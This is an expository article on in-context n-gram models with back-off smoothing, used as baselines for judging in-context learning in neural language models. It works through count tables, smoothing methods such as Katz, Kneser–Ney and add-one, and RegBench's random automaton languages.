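# In-context n-gram models with back-off as baselines for measuring in-context learning

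## Why in-context learning needs a reference point

An in-context n-gram model is a simple method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. It takes the last few symbols of a prompt, finds where the same symbols occurred earlier in the prompt, and counts what came next. If it finds no match, it tries again with fewer symbols, which is called back-off. It uses no data from outside the prompt. Researchers use it as a baseline for neural language models because if a neural model predicts no better than the n-gram model, its score is not evidence that it does anything more elaborate than counting.

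A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its prediction depends on its weights and on the prefix, which is the tokens so far. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network computes. They are set in training and stay constant while the model runs, while the prefix changes with every prompt. A model completes "The capital of France is" from its weights, since the prompt doesn't contain the answer. In a long list where the made-up word "dax" is always followed by "wug", the model can learn that pattern only from the prefix. Most text mixes the two, and Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, note that a prediction can rest on the weights, on the current sequence or on both.

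In-context learning occurs when information in the prompt improves a model's predictions without changing the model's weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. Few-shot testing puts several solved examples of a task in the prompt and scores the model's answer to a new one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how much lower a model's prediction error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Neither measurement alone shows how the model used the prompt or how hard that was to do.

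### n-gram models and Markov chains

N-gram models are much older than neural language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the textbook account. An n-gram model predicts the next token from only the last n−1 tokens. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one token and a trigram model uses two. A unigram model uses none, so it predicts from overall frequencies.

Take the prefix a b a c a b b a b a. The table below counts which token followed which.

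| Token | Then a | Then b | Then c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The prefix ends in a. A bigram model uses the first row and gives b a probability of 3/4, c 1/4 and a zero. A trigram model matches the last two tokens, b a. That pair occurred twice before, followed once by c and once by b, so the trigram model gives c and b a probability of 1/2 each. The longer context is more specific, but it provides only two observations instead of four.

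These counts come from the prompt, which makes the model an in-context n-gram model. A corpus n-gram model takes its counts from a body of training text, where they can be much larger. In a set of 9,332 restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times. A prompt of a few hundred tokens rarely contains counts this high, and this scarcity is the main difficulty in building the in-context version.

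In an order-k Markov chain, the next token depends only on the last k tokens, so a (k+1)-gram model can fit the chain exactly. A bigram model matches an order-1 chain, and a trigram model matches an order-2 chain. A model with a smaller n misses part of the dependence, while one with a larger n includes all the relevant tokens but spreads the same observations over more contexts. With ten symbols, for example, there are ten one-token contexts and a hundred two-token contexts.

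### Measuring a prediction

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the token that occurred. If b comes next in the example, the bigram model's log loss is −ln(0.75), or about 0.29. If c comes next it is 1.39, and if a comes next it is infinite, because the model gave it zero probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. Jurafsky and Martin trained n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the unigram model, 170 for the bigram and 109 for the trigram. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

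Log loss needs nothing but the text. An experimenter who built the source also has the true probabilities of the next token, and can compare the whole predicted distribution with them. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions; it runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the extra log loss, on average, from predicting with q when the truth is p:

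KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

Total variation distance and KL divergence can disagree sharply. Suppose the true probabilities after a are 1/2 for b and 1/4 each for a and c. The bigram model's total variation distance from the truth is then only 0.25, but its KL divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a. Smoothing fixes this by giving some probability to continuations not yet seen. The simplest form adds one to every count before dividing, which here gives probabilities of 4/7 for b, 2/7 for c and 1/7 for a. The total variation distance falls to about 0.11 and the KL divergence to about 0.04.

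Expected log loss equals the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence from truth to prediction, an identity that *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) uses to analyse in-context prediction. Entropy is the randomness in the source itself, which no predictor can remove. In the smoothed example, the expected log loss is about 1.08, of which 1.04 is entropy. Someone who saw only the 1.08 could not tell that the prediction was nearly perfect.

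### Why a raw score is hard to interpret

A score means little on its own, partly because of entropy and partly because the task may be easy. On the sequence-completion task in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama3-8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 73.8. Random guessing scored 53.3, so the model seems to have learned something. But it did worse than simple counting, since a bigram model scored 83.3 and a 5-gram model scored 91.2.

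The answers may also have been in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let base models (models with no training beyond next-token prediction on a corpus) keep generating text after answering a test question, and checked whether they produced other questions from the same test. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 80.1% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, complete with reference answers, though none of that text was in the prompt. Its score on the benchmark fell from 91.21 to 17.21 when the leaked items were counted as wrong. This correction is severe, since the model might have solved some of those problems without recalling the answers, but a 74-point drop leaves very little of the score that can safely be credited to learning from the prompt.

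A less obvious case than leaked answers is that examples in a prompt can call up a skill the model already has. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 language models prompts with solved examples, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores dropped by only 0 to 5 points, with average drops of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. The examples still helped by showing the models which labels were available, what sort of text to expect and how to lay out an answer. But the models could hardly have learned the rule connecting inputs to labels from randomly labeled examples.

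One remedy is to test on material that no training corpus contains. *CL-bench* (2026) has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), experts wrote some of the contexts from scratch, including complete legal systems for fictional countries, and altered real facts in others. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks with the context and under 1% without it. This is good evidence that the successes depended on the prompt, but it doesn't show how difficult the solved tasks were. There is also no obvious mechanical rule to compare the model with on such tasks. A large part of the appeal of artificial sequences is that the experimenter can make the source new to the model and also run an n-gram counter on the same prompt.

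Measuring improvement along the prompt instead of the final score does not solve the problem. A counter also improves along the prompt, because a longer prefix contains more matches, so by the usual definition it is an in-context learner. A model can also improve a great deal along the prompt and still predict worse than another. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a "looped" one, which applies the same block of layers several times. At the largest size they tested, the looped model's loss fell further between early and late tokens but was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the sequence.

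### Chance, counting and the Bayes-optimal predictor

Chance, usually a uniform guess over the possible tokens, is the lowest of three useful reference points. A model that beats it has learned something, but possibly only which tokens are common.

At the other end is the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest expected log loss given the true distribution from which tasks come. The set-up in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) is typical: for every sequence the experimenter draws a fresh source from a fixed prior, then draws the sequence from that source. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, write the optimal prediction as a sum over all possible sources L:

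p(next | prefix) = Σ p(next | L, prefix) · p(L | prefix).

Each source makes its own prediction, and its weight in the sum depends on how common it is under the prior and how well it explains the prefix. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) shows that, for regression tasks with squared error, a model's expected error splits exactly into its gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor and a remainder that no model can reduce, so only the gap measures how well the model does.

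The optimum is easy to compute for some Markov chains, but often it can't be computed in practice. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew each chain's transition probabilities uniformly at random, which makes adding one to the bigram counts very nearly optimal. It falls slightly short because they drew the first token from the chain's long-run frequencies, so that token carries a little information about the chain, but the difference becomes negligible as the prompt grows. Akyürek and colleagues know of no efficient general algorithm for languages generated by random finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of states as they emit symbols. There are far too many possible machines to sum over.

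Counting within the prefix is the reference point between these two. Anyone can compute it for any prompt, whatever the source, and it uses the same tokens the neural model sees. When the neural model does worse, a lack of information can't be the reason, because a simple procedure extracted more from the same prompt. The counter's performance typically falls between the two, but not always. An unsmoothed counter that has found a single match gives one token a probability of 1, so its log loss can be far worse than that of a uniform guess.

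Statisticians would call the counter non-parametric, in the sense that nobody fits it beforehand and its counts start from zero with each prompt. Someone still has to choose the longest context it may use and how to smooth the counts, and the bigram and trigram models above disagreed about a ten-token prefix. "The n-gram baseline" is therefore a family of baselines, and a neural model can beat one and lose to another.

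None of these baselines has any information about how tasks are generated. Akyürek and colleagues write that such baselines "cannot pool information about the language-generating process across examples". In each state of their automata, every permitted next symbol is equally likely, and a model trained on thousands of these automata can learn that regularity. If it then encounters a state that has produced b three times and c once, it can treat the imbalance as chance and give the two symbols similar probabilities, whereas a baseline that relies on counts gives them probabilities near 3/4 and 1/4.

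Prior knowledge can even replace counting. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. When the set was small, the networks learned to identify which chain had produced the prefix and predict from that chain's stored probabilities. Identifying a familiar chain takes a shorter prefix than estimating a new one, so such a network can predict better than a counting model early in a prompt, but it fails on chains outside the set. A score above the counting baseline is therefore stronger evidence of in-context learning when the test sources are new, though even then the advantage may come from what the model learned about sources in general during training.

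### Induction heads

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are also worth comparing with counters because Olsson and colleagues described a circuit in them that does something close to a bigram lookup. The circuit consists of two attention heads, which are components that pass information between positions. The first head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses this to find earlier places where the current token occurred, attends to the token that came next and raises its probability. After "A B … A" it favours B, whatever A and B are, so it is applying a rule rather than using a stored table of word pairs. Later work describes n-gram heads, which match several preceding tokens; a head that matches m tokens computes (m+1)-gram statistics.

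Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models and mainly correlational evidence for large ones. Whether the proposal holds now seems to depend on how in-context learning is measured. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled selected heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. In all but the smaller models, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens depended more on induction heads, though the difference became less distinct as models grew. Kapl and colleagues found that removing induction heads harmed both measures in their models, so the two are not cleanly separated. Still, a counting baseline is probably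 more informative about next-token loss than about few-shot accuracy, which may depend largely on recognising the task.

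## How the predictor is built from a single prompt

Akyürek and colleagues give their in-context n-gram model as Algorithm 1 in an appendix. They take the back-off scheme from Chen and Goodman (1996), *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, which compares methods for corpus models. Katz (1987) introduced back-off in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component*, as part of IBM's work on speech recognition. In the early 1990s, speech-recognition researchers built cache language models, which mixed a corpus n-gram model with counts from the most recent words, so that a word became more probable once it had occurred. An in-context n-gram model is roughly the cache component without the corpus model.

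### Counting what is in the prompt

Algorithm 1 takes a prefix and a maximum order n, and returns a probability for every possible next token. The prompts in these experiments contain several strings from the same artificial language, with a separator between them. The program first splits the prefix at the separators and adds a padding character to each string. Splitting prevents it from counting n-grams that span two strings. These would be spurious because each string starts afresh.

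The program then counts all the n-grams in these strings, from single tokens up to runs of n. Take the prefix a b c a b d a b c c b a a b, over the alphabet a, b, c, d, with n = 3 and no separators. The last two tokens are a b, so these are the counts that matter (ignoring the padding for now):

| Context | Then a | Then b | Then c | Then d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
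| b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| none | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14 |

The pair a b occurs four times, but nothing follows the last occurrence yet, so the total is 3. A program that mistakenly divides by the number of times a b occurs would give c 2/4 and d 1/4, which sum to only 3/4.

Next the program smooths the counts, by a method that the pseudocode leaves open. Write h for the context (the last n−1 tokens), w for a candidate next token, c(hw) for the raw count of w after h, and c* for a smoothed count. For each candidate, the algorithm then applies this rule:

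P(w | h) = c*(hw) / c*(h) if c(hw) > 0

P(w | h) = α(h) · P(w | h′) otherwise

Here h′ is h without its oldest token. The model computes P(w | h′) with the same rule, so it can shorten the context several times. It backs off separately for each candidate token. In the example, the same prediction takes the probabilities of c and d from the context a b, and those of a and b from the shorter context b.

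The probabilities still have to add up to one, and two formulas take care of that. The first finds how much probability the seen continuations leave over:

β(h) = 1 − Σ c*(hw) / c*(h), summing over every w with c(hw) > 0

The second scales the shorter context's predictions so that together they fill exactly this amount:

α(h) = β(h) / Σ P(w | h′), summing over every w with c(hw) = 0

Without smoothing, β(h) is always zero for a context that has occurred before. The counts of the continuations add up to the count of the context, so their shares add up to one. In the example, 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so α(a b) is also zero. The model backs off for a and b, multiplies the result by zero, and gives the same prediction as plain trigram counts.

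### Unseen contexts and unseen continuations

A long match can fail in two ways, and only one requires smoothing. Sometimes the context itself is new. If the prefix ended in d c, for instance, there would be no earlier d c to look up. Katz handles this case separately by setting β to 1 and using the shorter context's prediction unchanged. Algorithm 1 gets the same result from its general formulas, because the sum in β is empty and α(h) equals 1 (provided the shorter context's probabilities add up to one).

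In the other case, the context has occurred before, but the candidate has never followed it, as with a and b in the example. The continuations already seen after that context have all the probability, so a little of it has to be moved to the unseen ones. An unsmoothed model with back-off can therefore handle new contexts and still have an infinite log loss. If a baseline is described as one that "falls back to shorter matches", it's worth checking which case is meant, since the phrase could refer to either.

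A baseline that outputs only its top prediction doesn't need to reserve probability for tokens it hasn't seen after the current context. It can use the longest context that has a match earlier in the prompt and pick the most common continuation. Researchers have compared a majority-vote baseline of this kind with pretrained models.

### The example with a discount

The simplest way to free some probability is to subtract a fixed discount D from every non-zero count and leave the total as it was. With D = 0.5, the trigram level gives:

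- c: (2 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.500
- d: (1 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.167
- β(a b) = 1 − 0.667 = 0.333, to divide between a and b

To divide it, the model needs the bigram level, which uses the same discount:

- c: (2 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.375
- a and d: (1 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.125 each
- β(b) = 1 − 0.625 = 0.375

b is the only candidate that has never followed b, so it gets the whole 0.375, whatever its overall frequency. The two candidates still without a trigram-level probability, a and b, have bigram probabilities of 0.125 and 0.375. These sum to 0.5, so α(a b) = 0.333 / 0.5 = 0.667. Multiplying each bigram probability by α(a b) gives 0.083 for a and 0.250 for b. The full prediction is c 0.500, d 0.167, a 0.083, b 0.250.

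Add-one smoothing without back-off is quicker. It adds 1 to each of the four trigram counts and 4 to the total, which gives probabilities of 3/7 for c, 2/7 for d, and 1/7 each for a and b.

Suppose b comes next. The raw counts give b a probability of zero, so their log loss is infinite. Add-one has a log loss of ln 7, or 1.95. Back-off has the lowest loss of the three, −ln(0.25), or 1.39, but a uniform guess over four symbols would get the same.

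Back-off does well here partly by accident. It gives b three times the probability of a, although a has followed b once and b has never followed itself. The bigram level set aside 0.375 for unseen continuations, and in such a small alphabet only one symbol could receive it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same probability would be spread over thousands of candidates. The result is also very sensitive to the discount D. For this prefix the probability of b is 2D² / (1 + 2D), so lowering D from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts it from 0.25 to 0.017 and raises the log loss to 4.09.

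Small alphabets cause another problem one step later. Once b has arrived, all four symbols have followed b. A bigram model with a discount of 0.5 then gives c a probability of 0.3 and the others 0.1 each, which adds up to 0.6. The missing 0.4 is reserved for unseen continuations, but none remain, so α(b) would be 0.4 divided by zero. Akyürek and colleagues write that the normalisation makes the probabilities sum to one, but this requires at least one unseen continuation. A program has to check for this exception and rescale the probabilities.

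### Padding instead of smoothing

The model that Akyürek and colleagues ran does not smooth its counts explicitly. It treats the padding character as one more thing that can follow a context, and then leaves the padding's share out of the sum in β. The reserve becomes

β(h) = c(h, padding) / c(h)

where c(h) now includes the occurrences that padding follows. They report that this worked slightly better than add-one smoothing. The padding has to come at the end of a string for it to work, since a character that occurs only at the beginning never follows anything.

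This gives b a nonzero probability in the example only if the last string, which is still unfinished, also gets a padding character. The appendix leaves this open. With the padding, the context a b has four continuations, two c, one d and one padding, so the model gives c 0.5 and d 0.25 and reserves 0.25. At the bigram level, b has five continuations, so a gets 1/5 and the reserve of 1/5 goes to b. The trigram reserve therefore splits evenly between a and b, at 0.125 each, and the log loss if b comes next is 2.08. Without the padding, a b has never ended a string, so β is zero and the log loss is infinite again.

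Without final padding, a new continuation gets zero probability whenever its context has occurred before but never at the end of a string. With final padding this can't happen, because the current context always has at least one padding continuation and the reserve is at least 1/c(h). In both versions, a symbol that hasn't occurred in the prompt gets zero probability from the unigram counts. The predictor therefore needs another level below them, such as a uniform distribution over the alphabet, which the pseudocode doesn't include.

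A reserve of 1/c(h) seems a reasonable rule of thumb, since it shrinks as evidence builds up. Basing the reserve on earlier string endings is harder to justify. In these experiments each string stops at a randomly chosen length, so a string ending after b has no bearing on whether a new symbol might follow b. Still, the choice probably does less harm here than it would elsewhere, because Akyürek and colleagues score predictions by accuracy and total variation distance, which both stay finite when the model wrongly gives a token zero probability.

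### Other ways to smooth the same counts

**Add-α smoothing** generalises add-one:

P(w | h) = (c(hw) + α) / (c(h) + α|V|)

|V| is the number of possible tokens, and the constant α has nothing to do with the back-off weight α(h). The University of Notre Dame's *Natural Language Processing* (2016), a set of lecture notes, rewrites this kind of formula as a mixture of the observed frequencies and a uniform guess. For a single context, the observed frequencies have a weight of c(h) / (c(h) + α|V|). In the example that is 3/7, so add-one leaves more than half the weight on a uniform guess. With 50,000 possible tokens and three observations, the frequencies would have a weight of 0.00006 and the model would have learned practically nothing from the prompt. Anyone who uses add-α on ordinary text has to make α tiny.

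Add-α also has a counterpart in the training of neural networks. Label smoothing is a common training technique that penalises a network for straying too far from a uniform prediction. Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, prove that for an n-gram model a penalty of strength γ is equivalent to adding γ / m to every count, where m is the number of possible next symbols, including an end-of-string symbol. The derivation is short if the penalty has the same total weight in every context. Minimising

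−Σ c(hw) log q(w) − (γ/m) Σ log q(w)

over distributions q gives q(w) = (c(hw) + γ/m) / (c(h) + γ), which is the add-α formula. If the penalty instead grows with the number of times the context occurs, as it does when every training token carries its own penalty, the result is a fixed mixture with the uniform distribution, and its influence doesn't fade as counts rise. Malagutti and colleagues also turned other n-gram smoothing methods into training penalties. On two small datasets, penalties based on the more complex methods did better than label smoothing at language modelling and about as well at translation. The methods can evidently still be useful, at least at that scale.

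**Absolute discounting** is the fixed subtraction from the worked example. Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, the much longer journal version of their comparison, define it with interpolation:

P(w | h) = max(c(hw) − D, 0) / c(h) + [D · u(h) / c(h)] · P(w | h′)

Here u(h) is the number of different tokens that have followed h. The shorter context now contributes to every candidate, including c and d, whereas under back-off it contributes only to unseen ones. In the example, with D still at 0.5 and plain frequencies at the unigram level, the probability of b falls from 0.250 to 0.045. This is lower than the 0.086 for a, which has at least followed b before.

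**Jelinek–Mercer smoothing** leaves the counts alone and mixes the levels directly:

P(w | h) = λ(h) · c(hw)/c(h) + (1 − λ(h)) · P(w | h′)

If the recursion ends in a uniform distribution and every λ(h) is below one, no token gets zero probability. The usual way to choose λ(h) is to tune it on held-out text, with contexts grouped by how often they occur. Chen and Goodman cite earlier work in which one value for all contexts performed poorly. A single prompt has no text to spare for tuning. Witten–Bell smoothing, which comes from text compression, avoids tuning by setting 1 − λ(h) to u(h) / (u(h) + c(h)). A context that has had many different continuations relative to its count then relies more on shorter contexts. For the context a b in the example, 1 − λ(h) is 2/5.

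**Katz back-off** uses the same rule as Algorithm 1 but discounts rare counts more carefully. It relies on the Good–Turing estimate, which replaces a count r by

r* = (r + 1) · n(r+1) / n(r)

where n(r) is the number of different n-grams that occur exactly r times. Katz trusts counts above about k = 5 and leaves them alone. He multiplies a smaller count by

d(r) = [r*/r − (k+1)·n(k+1)/n(1)] / [1 − (k+1)·n(k+1)/n(1)]

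and passes what this frees to unseen continuations, in proportion to the shorter context's predictions. On a large corpus the n(r) are big, stable numbers. On a 14-token prompt they are useless. The example contains ten trigrams that occur once, one that occurs twice and none that occur more often. That makes d(1) equal to 0.2 and d(2) equal to 0, so a b c, the only trigram with any repetition behind it, loses its whole count. Since c counts as seen, it gets nothing from back-off either. The most frequent continuation in the prompt ends up with a probability of zero and d with 0.067, while a and b share the remaining 0.933.

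Malagutti and colleagues note this weakness of Good–Turing and mention that missing values of n(r) can be filled in by regression, but two non-zero values give the regression little to fit. Chen and Goodman describe a different problem with Katz's method. If all the continuations of a context have counts above k, nothing is discounted and new continuations get zero probability. In a prompt, this would happen with any nearly deterministic pattern, such as when all six occurrences of *a* have been followed by *b*. Chen and Goodman fixed this by giving unseen continuations a small extra count.

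A standard formula for the absolute discount is also unreliable on so little data. It sets D to n(1) / (n(1) + 2n(2)), which is 0.83 for the trigrams here and 0.78 for the bigrams. With these discounts and back-off, b gets 0.51 and c only 0.39, so the model's best guess is b, the one symbol that has never followed b. For single prompts, it is safer to use constant discounts chosen in advance.

The table lists the predictions for the example from each method except Katz. Jelinek–Mercer uses λ = 0.5 at every level, and both Jelinek–Mercer and Witten–Bell use a uniform distribution at the lowest level. "Add-one with back-off" is Algorithm 1 with add-one as its smoothing step. Like plain add-one, it reserves a total probability of 2/7 for a and b, but it divides that probability between them according to the bigram level.

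| Method | a | b | c | d | Log loss if b | Log loss if c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trigram counts | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | infinite | 0.41 |
| Add-one | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 1.95 | 0.85 |
| Add-one with back-off | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 2.35 | 0.85 |
| Discount 0.5, back-off | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Discount 0.5, interpolated | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.652 | 0.217 | 3.11 | 0.43 |
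| Padding, last string included | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Jelinek–Mercer | 0.138 | 0.076 | 0.516 | 0.269 | 2.58 | 0.66 |
| Witten–Bell | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.552 | 0.276 | 2.86 | 0.59 |

### Which method is best

A single prediction isn't enough to rank the methods, because their order nearly reverses between the last two columns. If c comes next, the raw counts do best.

For some sources, theory identifies the best predictor. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of generating a random Markov chain. In one, each context's next-token probabilities are drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities). The Bayes-optimal predictor is then exactly add-α on the full context, with α equal to the Dirichlet parameter. Shorter contexts don't help, because what followed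 c b gives no information about what will follow a b. If the example came from such a chain of order 2 with α = 1, the add-one row would be the optimal prediction. Back-off with a discount of 0.5 would then have an expected log loss 0.085 higher on this prediction, even though it does better when b comes next.

In the other set-up, D'Angelo and colleagues draw each long context's next-token probabilities from a distribution centred on those of its shorter suffix. Contexts that end in the same token then tend to have similar continuations, so it makes sense to back off or interpolate, but the optimal predictor no longer has a simple formula. Natural language is surely closer to this set-up, since "the old dog" and "the brown dog" have much the same continuations.

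There is plenty of evidence from natural-language corpora, though not all of it carries over to prompts. Katz trained on about 750,000 words of office correspondence and tested on 100 sentences. His trigram model had a perplexity of 88, against 89 for Jelinek–Mercer and 91 for a third method. Because the gap was so small, his stronger argument was that back-off was easier to build and use. Chen and Goodman later tested many methods on four corpora with a wide range of training sizes, and found that Jelinek–Mercer was better than Katz on small training sets but worse on large ones. For trigrams on their two news corpora, Katz overtook Jelinek–Mercer at around 50,000 to 100,000 sentences. Additive smoothing was much worse than their simple baseline unless data was abundant.

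They also compared back-off and interpolation directly. With absolute discounting, interpolation was better on small datasets and back-off on large ones. Even a long prompt is a small dataset by these standards, which suggests that an interpolated baseline would often be stronger than Algorithm 1, at least on text.

A variant of Kneser–Ney smoothing, which is absolute discounting with a different lower level, performed best throughout. Chen and Goodman illustrate it with "Francisco", a word that may be common in a corpus but only follows "San". When an ordinary model backs off, it gives "Francisco" a high probability because the word is frequent, even though it is unlikely after any word other than "San". Kneser–Ney therefore scores a word at the lower level by the number of different words it has followed, which is one for "Francisco".

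Their smallest training sets had 100 sentences, roughly the length of a long prompt, but their vocabularies had between about 10,000 and 54,000 words. In an artificial language with four symbols, a few dozen tokens can cover most of the two-token combinations. The poor record of additive smoothing on newspaper text is therefore no reason to avoid it for small Markov chains, where it may be optimal.

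### Updating the counts

Akyürek and colleagues describe training a separate n-gram model for each example at each time step, but a program can keep each example's tables and update them as tokens arrive. A new token completes only one new n-gram of each length, so with n = 3 each update takes three additions, or about 3,000 for a 1,000-token prompt. Rebuilding the tables at every position would take about 1.5 million. If the program pads the unfinished string, it also has to remove the old padding counts before adding the new ones.

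Katz could compute every normaliser α(h) in advance, which he considered one of the method's advantages. In a prompt these values keep changing, because a new token alters the short contexts that many longer ones depend on, so it is easier to compute α(h) only for a prediction that uses it. The sum over unseen continuations takes little computation even with a large vocabulary, because it equals one minus the sum over seen continuations, and there are usually few of those in a prompt.

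The predictor also needs little memory. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion trigrams, but a 1,000-token prompt contains fewer than 1,000 of them. Akyürek and colleagues note that a trie, a tree in which n-grams with the same beginning share a branch, can store in-context n-grams compactly and look them up quickly. The baseline takes almost no compute compared with running a neural network on the same prompt.

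### Choices that change the score

The maximum order has little effect when long contexts are new. In the example, a a b has not occurred earlier, so a 4-gram model would make the same prediction as the trigram model. Problems arise when a long context has occurred exactly once. With a discount of 0.5, the token that followed it gets a probability of at least one half, even if the shorter contexts strongly favor other tokens. Raising n makes these single matches more common. Prediction by partial matching and context tree weighting, two methods from data compression, handle the choice of context length in more elaborate ways.

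The discount, or the parameter that replaces it, can matter as much as the choice of method. Chen and Goodman found that badly set parameters raised cross-entropy by between a few hundredths of a bit and more than a bit per word (one bit is 0.69 on the natural-log scale used here). The best setting also changed with the size of the training set. For an in-context model, the training set is the prefix, which grows with every token, so a constant that suits position 50 is unlikely to be best at position 500.

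Separators determine which n-grams exist. If a separator stood between the fifth and sixth tokens of the example, a b d would no longer be a trigram, and c would be the only token that had followed a b. Padding at the start of each string would let the model learn which symbols strings tend to begin with. This is useful in the languages that Akyürek and colleagues generated, because each has a single starting state. Without padding, the model has to predict the first symbol of a new string from overall frequencies.

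Tokenisation changes how much text an n-gram covers. If a tokeniser merges each a b into one token, the example becomes ten tokens long, and a bigram model finds the same continuations, c twice and d once, that previously required a trigram model. With add-one smoothing, the probability of c drops from 3/7 to 3/8 because there are now five possible tokens. Real tokenisers can also split the same word differently depending on the spaces or punctuation around it, so the counter can miss repeated words. The baseline still has to use the neural model's tokens, even when another tokenisation would suit it better.

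The natural way to set the order and the discount is to try several values on other prompts from the same source. This gives the baseline a little information from outside the prompt, but one or two numbers can hold little about a source. A badly tuned baseline is the greater danger because it makes the neural model look better than it is.

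## Random regular languages: the RegBench experiments

Akyürek and colleagues built their in-context n-gram model for RegBench, a benchmark that tests whether a neural network can learn a new artificial language from a few example strings. They used the model first as a baseline and then as a possible description of what a trained transformer computes. The 2024 results come from small networks trained from scratch on the task.

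### How RegBench makes its languages

For each language, a program generates a random finite automaton with 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols, drawn from a common set of 18. Each state gets one to four outgoing edges, which have different symbols and lead to different states, never back to the state itself. A symbol without an edge is illegal in that state. The program then merges states that behave identically and makes all edges from a state equally likely.

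The program generates each string by following random edges from the start state for 1 to 50 steps and recording the symbol on each edge. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one language, with separators between them, and averages about 382 symbols. Training sets range from 150 to 40,000 prompts. The test set has 500 prompts, all from automata that don't appear in training, so a network can't succeed by memorizing the training languages.

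Here is a small automaton that follows these rules, with state 1 as the start.

| State | Legal symbols and where they lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | e → 2, f → 4 |
| 2 | a → 3, c → 1 |
| 3 | b → 2 |
| 4 | a → 5, d → 1 |
| 5 | b → 4 |

A string from this language might begin e a b a b c f a b d. After e, the automaton alternates between states 2 and 3 until it emits c. After f, it alternates between states 4 and 5 until it emits d.

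Suppose the last two symbols are a b. If the last letter from the pair e and f was e, the next symbol is a or c, with equal probability. If it was f, the next symbol is a or d, also with equal probability. A trigram model conditions only on a b, so even with an endless prompt its prediction would converge to 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for c and d, a total variation distance of 0.25 from the truth at these positions. A 4-gram model distinguishes the two cases after e a b but not after b a b. A larger n distinguishes them in more contexts but never in all, because the automaton can go around the loop any number of times. The language therefore isn't a Markov chain of any fixed order, and no n-gram model fits it exactly.

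No two edges from a state share a symbol, so each string determines a single path through the automaton. The researchers can therefore look up the true next-symbol probabilities at every position and use them to compute two measures. Accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable symbol is legal, even if a different symbol came next. The other measure is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, averaged over positions.

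Accuracy is a lenient measure. In the example, the trigram model's top choice after a b is a, which is legal in both states, so the prediction is scored as correct even though the model gives a quarter of its probability to an illegal symbol. Assuming 2.5 legal symbols per position (the midpoint of the range), a uniform guess over all 18 symbols would have a total variation distance of about 0.86, and a symbol picked at random would be legal about 14% of the time.

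### Two baselines in place of the optimum

Computing the Bayes-optimal predictor is infeasible here because there are too many automata to average over. With 12 states and 18 symbols, there are more than 10⁸⁰, even if automata that differ only in how their states are numbered count as one. A prompt rules out most of them, but finding and weighting the rest still requires a huge search.

Akyürek and colleagues instead used two predictors that can be computed. One is the in-context n-gram model with back-off. The other is a hidden Markov model, which moves between states that an observer can't see and emits a symbol from each. They fitted it to the strings in the prompt to try to recover the automaton itself.

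The Baum–Welch algorithm fits the model by starting with a guess at all the transition and emission probabilities, then repeating two steps. First it uses the current guess to calculate how probable each hidden state is at each position in the prompt. Then it re-estimates the transition and emission probabilities from these state probabilities. Each round never makes the prompt less probable under the model. The program then runs the fitted model along the unfinished last string to calculate the probability of each possible current state, and from these the probability of each next symbol.

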